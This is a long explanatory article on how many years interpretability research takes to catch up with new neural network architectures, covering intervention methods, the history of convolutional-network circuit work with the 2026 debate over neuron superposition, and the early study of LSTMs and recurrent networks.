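# How long interpretability takes to catch up with a new neural network architecture

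## What counts as adoption, and what counts as understanding

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by running examples through it and nudging each number in whatever direction reduces the error. The finished network may translate or recognise faces, but nobody has written down the procedure it follows. Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out that procedure.

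Interpretability researchers' tools depend on a network's architecture, which engineers keep changing. Convolutional networks, which scan an image patch by patch, came first. LSTMs followed, which read a text one step at a time and keep a memory, and then transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. State-space models, a newer family, again keep a running memory. Interpretability work has tended to start late. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Measuring that gap in years requires deciding when an architecture counts as adopted and when it counts as understood.

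### Architecture and weights

An architecture is the fixed plan of a network: its layers, what each layer computes, and how they connect. The weights are the numbers that training fills in. One very common kind of layer computes

output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the list of numbers coming in, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets (also learned), and σ is a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The architecture settles this formula and the size of the grids, and says nothing about their contents. Fill them with random numbers and the output is noise. Train the same plan on French novels or on chess games and two quite different machines come out.

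Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network's weights to a compiled program, which people cannot read, and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs the program. Someone could know every instruction the machine supports and still not know whether the program is a spreadsheet or a game. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes straight from an objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. Unlike ordinary software, then, a neural network has no source code against which to check a proposed explanation.

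Knowing the architecture is still useful, because it limits what a network can compute and shows where information can travel. Barez and colleagues point to Minsky and Papert, who in 1969 worked out which functions particular kinds of network could not represent at all. What a network does within those limits depends on its weights.

### The parts researchers look at

A layer is one stage of a network's computation. The first layer of an image network, for example, might turn pixels into measurements of edges. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input, which might be 7 for the word "blue" and 0 for "table".

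Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things, such as French place names and legal disclaimers, so interpretability takes more than labelling each neuron. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, whether or not they match a single neuron. When a language model processes the word "dog", for example, features for "animal" and "pet" may be active, spread over many neurons.

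The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. For example, it might represent three countries with two neurons. Barez and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has no more features than neurons.

Features have to get from one place to another, and architectures differ most in how that happens. In a transformer each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later layers read. If an early layer adds "this bank is beside a river" to the sum, a much later layer can pick it up. In symbols, the stream after layer ℓ is

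h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything layers 1 to ℓ have added)

where h₀ is the coded form of the input. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into contributions and ask what each component put in. A recurrent state is a different sort of memory. The network updates it at each token (a word or piece of a word), so that the new state is a function of the old state and the current token. After "The keys on the old table", one part of the state might hold the fact that the subject is plural. Whatever token 5 contributed has passed through 495 updates by token 500, and at each one the network may have mixed it, scaled it or thrown it away.

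A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small model that completes repeated text. After the model has processed "Dursley" once, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", it predicts "urs" when it reads "D" again. One attention head (a transformer component that moves information between tokens) records which token came before each token, and a second head uses that record to find what followed "D" last time.

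### One toy network, three tools

Rai and colleagues explain intervention with a pair of prompts, "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". Suppose a network answers them with two components, A and B, that add to a score, where a positive score means "Paris" and a negative one means "Rome". The numbers here are invented. A adds +4 when the country is France and −4 when it is Italy. B adds +1 for either country, as might happen if the network's training text mentioned Paris more often.

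Ablation is the simpler test. The researcher runs the network normally, then again with one component's output replaced, most crudely by zero, and compares the scores. Activation patching needs three runs. The clean run uses the France prompt, the corrupt run uses the Italy prompt, and the researcher saves every internal value from both. The patch run repeats one of these runs with a single component's value swapped in from the other.

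| Run | A adds | B adds | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, untouched | +4 | +1 | +5 | Paris |
| Italy, untouched | −4 | +1 | −3 | Rome |
| France, A set to zero | 0 | +1 | +1 | Paris |
| France, B set to zero | +4 | 0 | +4 | Paris |
| France, A taken from Italy | −4 | +1 | −3 | Rome |
| France, B taken from Italy | +4 | +1 | +5 | Paris |
| Italy, A taken from France | +4 | +1 | +5 | Paris |

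The network needs A, but ablating it only on the France prompt would suggest otherwise, because the answer would still be "Paris". B favors "Paris" regardless of the country, so the same ablation on the Italy prompt would also give "Paris". Ablation makes B look mildly useful, but patching shows that it carries no information about the country.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting A's Italian value into the French run breaks the answer, which is evidence that A is necessary. Putting A's French value into the Italian run restores "Paris", which is evidence that A is sufficient, at least for this pair of prompts. Rai and colleagues recommend scoring by the difference between two candidate answers, as the toy does, so that a component that raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally doesn't affect the score.

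Zero is also a questionable replacement because the network may never produce it in normal running. If so, a failure could come mostly from the unusual value rather than from losing the component. Replacing A's output with its average over many prompts helps only partly. Suppose A's output is a pair of numbers: (1, 0) for France, (−0.5, 0.87) for Italy and (−0.5, −0.87) for Japan, which the last layer converts into +4, −4 and 0. These points lie on a circle, and their average is its centre, (0, 0), which A never outputs either. Rai and colleagues also use a circle to show this problem, which is the reason for borrowing a value from a real alternative prompt instead.

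The pairs also show superposition at work. Neither number stands for a country. The first is −0.5 for both Italy and Japan, and the second is positive for one and negative for the other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite such activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. On the toy it goes like this:

1. Run the network on many prompts and record A's pair, h, each time.
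2. Encode h into more slots than it has numbers, here three, by computing z = σ(W_in h + b). If training has found the right directions, France gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and σ turns the negatives into zero, leaving (1, 0, 0).
3. Decode, by multiplying each slot's value by that slot's own direction and adding up. One times (1, 0) gives back (1, 0).
4. Train the encoder and decoder to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small, where ĥ is the rebuilt pair. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sum of the slot values times a chosen constant λ, and it pushes most slots towards zero.
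5. See which prompts activate each slot, give it a name, and test the name. Switching the France slot off and the Italy slot on, then feeding the decoded pair back into the network, should move the score from +5 to −3.

The penalty in step 4 makes the SAE understate a feature that is fully present. For the France prompt, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the slot's value is 0.9 instead of 1. Later SAEs are designed to avoid this shrinkage.

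Real dictionaries are far larger, commonly four to eight times as wide as the activity they rewrite in a transformer's middle layers, and nobody knows the right directions beforehand. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the slots may almost never activate, and that many extracted features may have no causal role. Without step 5, the dictionary labels features but doesn't show which ones do.

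### How much a successful test proves

An older tool, the probe, is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to test whether it can read some fact from them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information inside a network does not show how the network uses it. A probe could read "France" from the toy's A even if the last layer ignored A.

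Interventions give better evidence of understanding, but a successful intervention on a component doesn't necessarily show what that component does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) separates four claims about attention heads. A head is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour, and decodable if a classifier can read task information from it. Repair succeeds if restoring the head's value on the same prompt restores the behaviour. Transfer succeeds if moving that value to a different prompt has the effect that the head's proposed role predicts. The heads in the study affected behaviour causally and were often decodable, and repair worked. Transfer mostly had no effect, had the opposite effect, or did no better than controls. The paper doesn't claim to prove that reusable states are absent, and it didn't test other components.

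There is no agreed standard for how much researchers must explain about an architecture before it counts as understood. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes the field as arguably still "pre-paradigmatic", with work left to do on what an explanation is. Any milestone for understanding is therefore partly a convention, and a usable one has to be low enough that someone has reached it.

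### Two starting dates and three milestones

First use is the date someone first published the architecture in working form. Adoption is the date it became standard in leading systems or entered a widely used product. Adoption is vaguer, since a design can be standard in translation while people who work on images ignore it.

The first milestone is the first description, a published method that shows what parts of the network respond to but does not test their effect. In the toy, a chart of A's output by country would qualify. The next is the first tested circuit, an account of how named components produce a named behaviour, confirmed by intervening on them. "A carries the country and B adds a constant", backed by the table of runs, would qualify. A circuit can meet this standard even if it covers only a small part of what the model does and has not passed the transfer test.

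The last milestone is general tooling, meaning released tools that others can apply to models as large as those in use. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers save, change or remove the activations of models such as the GPT-2 family. The library is very useful for research, but supporting models of GPT-2's size would not alone meet this milestone, because the systems people now use are much larger.

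A lag is the time from one of the starting dates to one of the milestones, and the choice of dates can change the answer by years. Suppose a hypothetical architecture is published in 2000 and enters a popular product in 2009. Its lag to any given milestone is nine years longer when measured from publication than from entry into the product.

| | First description, 2004 | First tested circuit, 2010 | General tooling, 2014 |
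|---|---|---|---|
| From first use, 2000 | 4 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| From adoption, 2009 | 5 years early | 1 year | 5 years |

The same circuit may have been understood within a year counting from adoption, or after ten years counting from first use. Counting from adoption is better if the concern is people relying on something unexplained. Counting from first use shows how long the problem was available to study, but it overstates the neglect, because few people study a network that nobody uses.

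Some milestones have not happened yet. If an architecture dates from 2021 and still has no general tooling in October 2026, its lag from first use is at least five years. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving out censored cases makes the average lag look too short. For example, three finished lags of 4, 6 and 8 years average 6 years, but including a fourth architecture that has already waited 12 years raises the average to at least 7.5. Comparisons between older and newer architectures are also skewed, because an architecture published in 2021 cannot yet have a finished lag of more than five years. Recent lags will therefore look short even if researchers have not become any faster.

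### Whether the work has to start again

The length of the next lag depends partly on how well existing interpretability methods work on the new architecture. Barez and colleagues say that researchers developed and tested the surveyed methods mostly on transformer language models, and they treat it as an open question whether the concepts and findings are specific to transformers. Researchers have adapted some techniques to state-space models, with varying success. The survey's unanswered questions about those models are fairly basic: how they store information in the recurrent state, whether superposition occurs there, and how to trace a cause through successive updates.

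The hopeful view is that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this view, in which different networks learn the same algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak version and less for the strong one, where much of the evidence comes from similarity scores that have proved fragile.

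*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) relies on a score of that kind, so its results call for some caution. Similarity between models fell from 0.875 in the layers before the model settles on an answer to 0.274 in the layers after, with the drop concentrated in a narrow band of layers. The paper predicts that findings about how models process input will carry over, but that findings about late-layer reasoning mostly will not.

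It also compared ordinary attention with grouped-query attention, a cheaper variant in which several heads share keys and values. The most influential single head could flip 43 to 63 per cent of answers in models with ordinary attention, and 20 per cent with grouped-query attention. Both kinds of model are transformers, but a method that looks for one decisive head would find much less in the second.

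Interpretability ideas seem to transfer between architectures more easily than the tools that implement them. Circuit analysis began in convolutional networks, as Barez and colleagues note, but the versions that researchers later wrote for transformers do not transfer directly back to convolutional networks.

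## Convolutional networks: use from 1989, circuits from 2020

Interpretability researchers have had more time with convolutional networks than with any other architecture still in wide use. They also had an easy start, because the inputs are pictures and many of the internals are more or less pictures too.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, its filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and applies the simple function σ:

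a_k(x, y) = σ( Σ W_k[i, j, c] · h[x+i, y+j, c] + b_k )

Here h is the incoming image, k is the number of the filter, i and j run over the positions in the grid, and c runs over the channels (red, green and blue in the first layer). A 3×3 filter whose columns hold −1, 0 and 1 gives a sum of 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) in the right-hand column. Over an evenly bright patch, the negative and positive terms cancel and the sum is 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and because it slides across the image, it detects them anywhere.

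Its output is a map of where the edges are. The next layer runs its own filters over the whole stack of maps, so it can combine edges into corners or textures. Many networks also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the maps, so each later filter covers more of the original picture. Researchers usually call a filter a neuron and treat its map as the neuron's activations. They can lay the map over the picture to see where the neuron responded. The weights that connect a neuron to one in the next layer also form a small grid that a person can look at.

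Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories published a working convolutional network in 1989, in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights. It misread about 5 per cent of the test digits. By 1998 LeCun's group had reported a commercial system that read several million cheques a day, so banks adopted the architecture early, but most computer vision researchers did not. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly every leading image classifier was convolutional,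 so 2012 is the better adoption date.

### Running the network backwards

AlexNet's designers printed its first-layer filters, and anyone could see edges and blobs of colour in them. Deeper filters act on other filters' maps, so printing them shows very little. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus got around this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They ran a photograph through the network, chose one strong activation, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and sent the survivor back down:

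1. Undo the pooling. Pooling throws away where each maximum came from, so they recorded the positions on the way up and put the values back there.
2. Set negative values to zero, as the network does on the way up.
3. Apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which spreads each value back over the inputs that fed it.
4. Repeat for each lower layer until the result is an image.

The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in various poses. The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer captured little medium-sized detail and that its large steps between filter positions left artefacts in the second. So Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters and halved the step, and the top-five error of a single network fell from about 18 to 16.5 per cent.

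They also ran a cruder experiment, sliding a grey square across a photograph and measuring the score for the correct label. In one picture of a car, lettering produced the strongest response in layer five, but the score depended most on the wheel. The strength of a neuron's response is therefore a poor guide to whether the network's answer depends on that neuron.

### Saliency maps and the tests some failed

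Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman proposed something simpler a month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Let S be the network's score for "dog". For small changes to the image I, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I

The gradient w measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A saliency map plots the size of this gradient at each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass, the same calculation used in training, so researchers could apply the method to any network they could train, and they later applied it to newer architectures.

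A gradient only measures the effect of small changes, though. Suppose a network scores "dog" as the smaller of 1 and (ears + tail), and both are present at strength 1. Changing either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though the ears and tail produced the whole score. Researchers developed many variants to fix such problems and to get cleaner maps. One of them, guided backpropagation, discards negative values at each step backward through the network and produces very sharp maps.

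Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, which should change any map that explains what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights coarse regions. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when they randomised the upper layers, and a method combining it with Grad-CAM also failed the test. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image, and their maps kept a visible outline of the object whatever the weights were. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise. Several methods gave much the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels.

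The failing methods were working partly as edge detectors. People who see the outline of a bird in a saliency map for "bird" tend to think the map is right, and for five years researchers had treated that impression as validation.

### Naming neurons by the thousand

David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues wanted a measurement that did not depend on anyone's impression. For *Network Dissection* (2017) they assembled about 63,000 images in which people had outlined 1,197 concepts, among them colours, textures, parts and objects. They then took each neuron in turn and found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5 per cent of the time. They marked the regions of each image where it passed that level, and compared the marked regions with the outlines of each concept:

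overlap score = (area in both) / (area in either), summed over all the images

A neuron counts as a dog detector if its score for "dog" is above 0.04, which is a low bar. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, the dogs cover 100, and only 8 coincide, the neuron passes with a score of 8/192, or just under 0.042. The labels are best read as "more about dogs than about anything else on the list", and a neuron that responds to something nobody outlined gets no label.

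The most useful experiment in the paper randomly mixed the neurons of a layer together in a way that kept all the information, so the network could in principle be just as accurate. The number of concepts that matched a single neuron fell sharply. This result, which became relevant again in 2026, suggests that training at least partly lines concepts up with individual neurons, since mixing should have made no difference if concepts lay in arbitrary directions.

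Bau's group later moved from labelling neurons to removing them. In work published in September 2020, they switched off the four units in a scene classifier that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81 to 64 per cent (guessing would give 50), and accuracy across all scene types hardly changed.

### Images made to order

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert used optimisation instead of photographs. They fixed the network's weights, started from random noise, and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. On its own, this produces high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron but are unrecognisable. To get recognisable images, they made small random shifts, rotations and rescalings between steps, so that only patterns that survived these changes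 could build up. They also calculated the steps in a form that doesn't favour fine detail.

Feature visualization is attractive because it separates what drives a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. For example, photographs of dogs often contain grass, but a synthetic image need not. However, people may learn less from synthetic images than from ordinary ones. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Judy Borowski and colleagues asked volunteers to predict which of two pictures would excite a neuron more. Volunteers were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92 per cent of the time after seeing photographs that strongly excited the neuron.

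Olah's group worked on InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that won that year's ImageNet competition. They also ran the optimisation several times, rewarding the resulting images for differing from each other. For neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, this produced both animal faces and car bodies. That neuron, 4e:55, became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

### The circuits in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) changed the question from what activates a neuron to how the network builds it from other neurons. It made three claims: features are the basic units of a network, features connect through weights to form circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It presented the third as the most speculative.

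*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020) traces how a car-detecting neuron gets its input from three neurons in the previous layer, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window neuron form a small grid that is positive at the top and negative at the bottom, and the weights from the wheel neuron are the reverse. Windows above wheels therefore excite the car neuron, while wheels above windows inhibit it. The paper also traces two mirror-image pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron takes input from both, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way.

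The team studied curve detectors most thoroughly. Each of these neurons, found in a fairly early layer, responds to curved edges of one orientation, and together they cover most orientations. The team collected seven lines of evidence that the neurons detect curves. Images optimised to excite the neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons also respond to computer-drawn curves of the right angle and radius. When an image rotates, one detector's response fades as the next one's rises. Each detector's incoming weights are laid out along an arc, and the neurons that use its output respond to things containing curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the team rebuilt a detector. *Curve Detectors*, published in June 2020, studied the neurons themselves more fully. Strong activations were nearly always responses to curves, but weak ones were much less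 consistent, and the same difficulty returned with language models.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) told the whole of the construction. InceptionV1 starts with simple edge filters, combines them into lines, then into rough curves, and then into curve detectors. The researchers found that the weights between these families follow one rule, repeated at every angle. Simplified, the weight from a line neuron that prefers angle ψ to a curve neuron of orientation θ, at position p on the filter grid, is

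w(ψ, θ, p) ≈ f( ψ − tangent of curve θ at p )

where f is positive when the two angles agree and negative when they are far apart. A line that runs along the curve is evidence for it, and a line that cuts across it is evidence against. Thousands of weights reduce to something that fits in a sentence.

They then tested the rule by using it to fill in by hand the weights of an empty network with the same architecture, with no training data or optimisation. The resulting neurons responded to photographs and synthetic curves much as the originals did, though not identically. A wrong account of the weights would most likely have produced neurons that respond to nothing in particular, so the test is hard to pass by luck.

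This work explains very little of InceptionV1. The curve detectors are a handful of neurons in a layer of 480, and the late layers, where the network combines evidence into a label, remained mostly unexplained. The model was also six years old by then, and larger networks had already overtaken it.

Vision transformers arrived between *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits*. In October 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which describes cutting a picture into square patches and feeding them to a transformer as if they were words. After training on about 300 million images, the transformer matched or outperformed the best convolutional networks. A vision transformer mostly has no fixed grid of weights between neighbouring positions, because attention determines for each image which patches exchange information. Researchers therefore can't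 identify a car detector by finding a grid of weights with windows at the top. By 2021 Olah had left for the new company Anthropic, where his group took up language models. *Distill*, the online journal that published the Circuits articles, stopped publishing in July 2021.

### Cammarata's rereading

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers revealed curve detectors that the 2020 work had missed, filling gaps in the original family. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. In 2024 this looked like a routine completion of the 2020 work, and superposition (more features than neurons, so neurons share them) seemed to explain why some detectors had not been found earlier.

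Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and led the curve studies, now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for this network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that most neurons have an intelligible function and that researchers had misread them, though he labels the essay a working hypothesis. He proposes "recursive generalization" instead, in which a neuron that has learned one pattern extends to neighbouring ones during training. In his example from a language model, a neuron began with the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and then covered "do it yourself", which contains no "iy".

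Cammarata's main example is the famous neuron 4e:55. He looked again at the grid of cats and cars and concluded that they share a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. The V shape explains the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts new cases, including ones where the neuron doesn't respond. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

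Cammarata's second correction weakens *Zoom In* more than the V shape does. *Zoom In* showed a car feature in one layer spreading into a set of dog neurons in the next, and interpreted this as the network storing the car in shared neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing downstream uses that combination. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another. In 2023, Anthropic researchers cited the cat-and-car neuron in the Transformer Circuits Thread to argue that single neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, so a good deal of later work on language models started from this evidence.

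He also retrained InceptionV1, whose original last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. With later, ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he counts 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons as easily interpretable. He reports similar results across a 300-fold range of sizes. But these networks have a different architecture from the original. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers were again hard to interpret, though he found that the least interpretable neurons he followed had expanded to respond to related features rather than arbitrary mixtures.

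### The language-model figures and the replies

Cammarata extends the argument to transformers, with AI agents running many of the experiments. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He cautions in a footnote that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and that the sets he examined more closely were small.

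People online compared the new result with 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. That project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, with weaker tools and a different measure. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objected that nobody had shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent. A closer comparison comes from Hindustan Times, which reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now judges about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four points either way, but the definition of "one main meaning" changed between the two studies, which matters far more.

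Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, criticised that definition. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what makes a neuron single-meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, and that a neuron that looks harmless might contribute to something harmful in combination with another. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, was harsher. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

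Nanda's complaint about definitions is reasonable, since a determined person can find a theme in almost any list of objects. The remedy is to make the description predict something. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, published on 10 November. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge model given these descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. Random text is an easy contrast, and their second test is more impressive. They switched a neuron off, then substituted activations simulated from its description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations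 raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so they argue for concentrating on the strong ones.

Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, not the model in the essay's audit, so their results support the general idea but don't test the 90 per cent figure. Nanda's worry about completeness applies to the activations they set aside.

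Outside Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported months before the essay, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), also outside Goodfire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". These results support Cammarata fairly well on the narrower point, though a neuron can still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

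### What this does to the dates

The curve circuit finding still holds, because Cammarata's criticism concerns the polysemantic neurons and the late layers, and the hand-built detectors of 2021 work as they did before. The dates of the convolutional milestones therefore do not change. The first description came in November 2013, 24 years after first use and about a year after AlexNet. The first tested circuit came in March 2020, 31 years after first use and seven and a half after AlexNet. A stricter reader would date the first tested circuit to the full rebuild in January 2021, because the definition requires an intervention and most of the 2020 evidence came from reading weights and showing the network pictures.

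Some general tools came first. Google researchers released Lucid, a library for feature visualization, in early 2018, and in April 2020 OpenAI put pictures of the neurons in eight vision networks online as Microscope. These tools show neurons in networks of practical size, but working out a circuit from the pictures and the weights still took skilled manual work. For the Circuits articles, a small team needed most of a year to finish the work on curve detectors.

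The 2020 account is unfinished, however. In 2024 it was still missing curve detectors, and in 2026 one of its authors withdrew its best-known example of superposition. Cammarata says he mostly understands the retrained version of the network, which has a modified architecture. The original InceptionV1, which Google built in 2014, still has deep layers that nobody has fully explained.

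## LSTMs: use from 1997, causal accounts from 2019

The LSTM (long short-term memory) network came eight years after the convolutional network, but researchers published a tested circuit for it a year before one for the convolutional network. By the time the LSTM circuit was published, in March 2019, transformers had overtaken LSTMs in language processing, the field the circuit came from.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to fix a weakness in earlier recurrent networks. A plain recurrent network rewrites its whole state at every token:

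h_t = tanh( W · [x_t, h_{t−1}] )

Here x_t is the coded form of the current token, h_{t−1} is the previous state, W is a grid of weights, and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. During training, an error signal travels back through every rewrite of the state. If each rewrite shrinks the signal by a tenth, less than 1/30,000 of it remains after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn that word 1 mattered to word 100.

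### How the cell works

An LSTM carries a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and mostly changes it by adding to it. At each token the network computes four lists from x_t and h_{t−1}, each with its own weights. Three of them are gates, with values between 0 and 1: the input gate i, the forget gate f and the output gate o. The fourth, g, holds candidate values between −1 and 1. Then, entry by entry,

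c_t = f × c_{t−1} + i × g

h_t = o × tanh(c_t)

The forget gate sets how much of the old value to keep, the input gate how much of the candidate to write, and the output gate how much of the result the rest of the network can read. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell copies its value forward unchanged, and the error signal passes back through it without shrinking. (The 1997 design had no forget gate. Schmidhuber and two colleagues added it in 1999, so that a network could clear its cells.)

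One cell might store whether the subject of a sentence is plural as the network reads "The boys near the car".

| Token | f | i | g | Cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boys | 0 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |

The output gate now opens, and the positive value favours "greet" over "greets". If the gates had been reversed at "car", the cell would hold −0.9 and the network would favour "greets".

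The same table shows why a memory cell is harder to inspect than an image filter. The tokens at which this cell is high are "boys", "near", "the" and "car", three of which have nothing to do with plurals. An image neuron's map shows where in the picture the cause lies, but the cause of a cell's value may be any earlier token. The weights are also less informative than in a convolutional network, where a positive weight from a window detector always counts in favour of a car. An LSTM's gates multiply everything, so a connection may matter at one token and do nothing at the next. Feature visualization is also hard to apply, because it relies on changing the input in small steps, as when an optimiser makes a pixel slightly brighter, and there are no small steps between the words "car" and "cat".

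Real LSTMs are also messier than the toy example. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the visualisation system RNNVis, pointed out that each unit relates to many words and each word to many units.

LSTMs remained a specialist tool for over a decade. In 2013 Alex Graves and colleagues used them to set a record on a speech recognition benchmark, and in 2014 a Google team used them to translate English into French. Google Translate began switching to an LSTM system in September 2016. LSTMs have no adoption date as clear as 2012 is for convolutional networks, so the lags below are measured from both the 2013 speech result and the 2016 switch.

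### Fixed points, before anyone tried an LSTM

Attempts to explain recurrent networks are older than the LSTM. Barez and colleagues cite work from 1992 and 1996 that sorted a network's states into a few groups and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to its input.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, which *Neural Computation* published in 2013, treated the network as a physical system whose state moves through space. They looked for places where the motion stops. One of their examples has a state of only two numbers, which move at the speeds

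ẋ₁ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁/2 − x₂

1. Define q = ½|F(x)|², where F(x) is the pair of speeds, and minimise q from many starting points. It reaches zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½), the fixed points.
2. At each one, compute the Jacobian, a table of how each speed changes when each number in the state changes slightly.
3. Find the Jacobian's eigenvalues, which give the rate at which a small push grows or dies away along particular directions. At (1, ½) both are −1, so the state returns after any small push. At (0, 0) they are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the state flows in along one direction and out along another. Such a point is a saddle.

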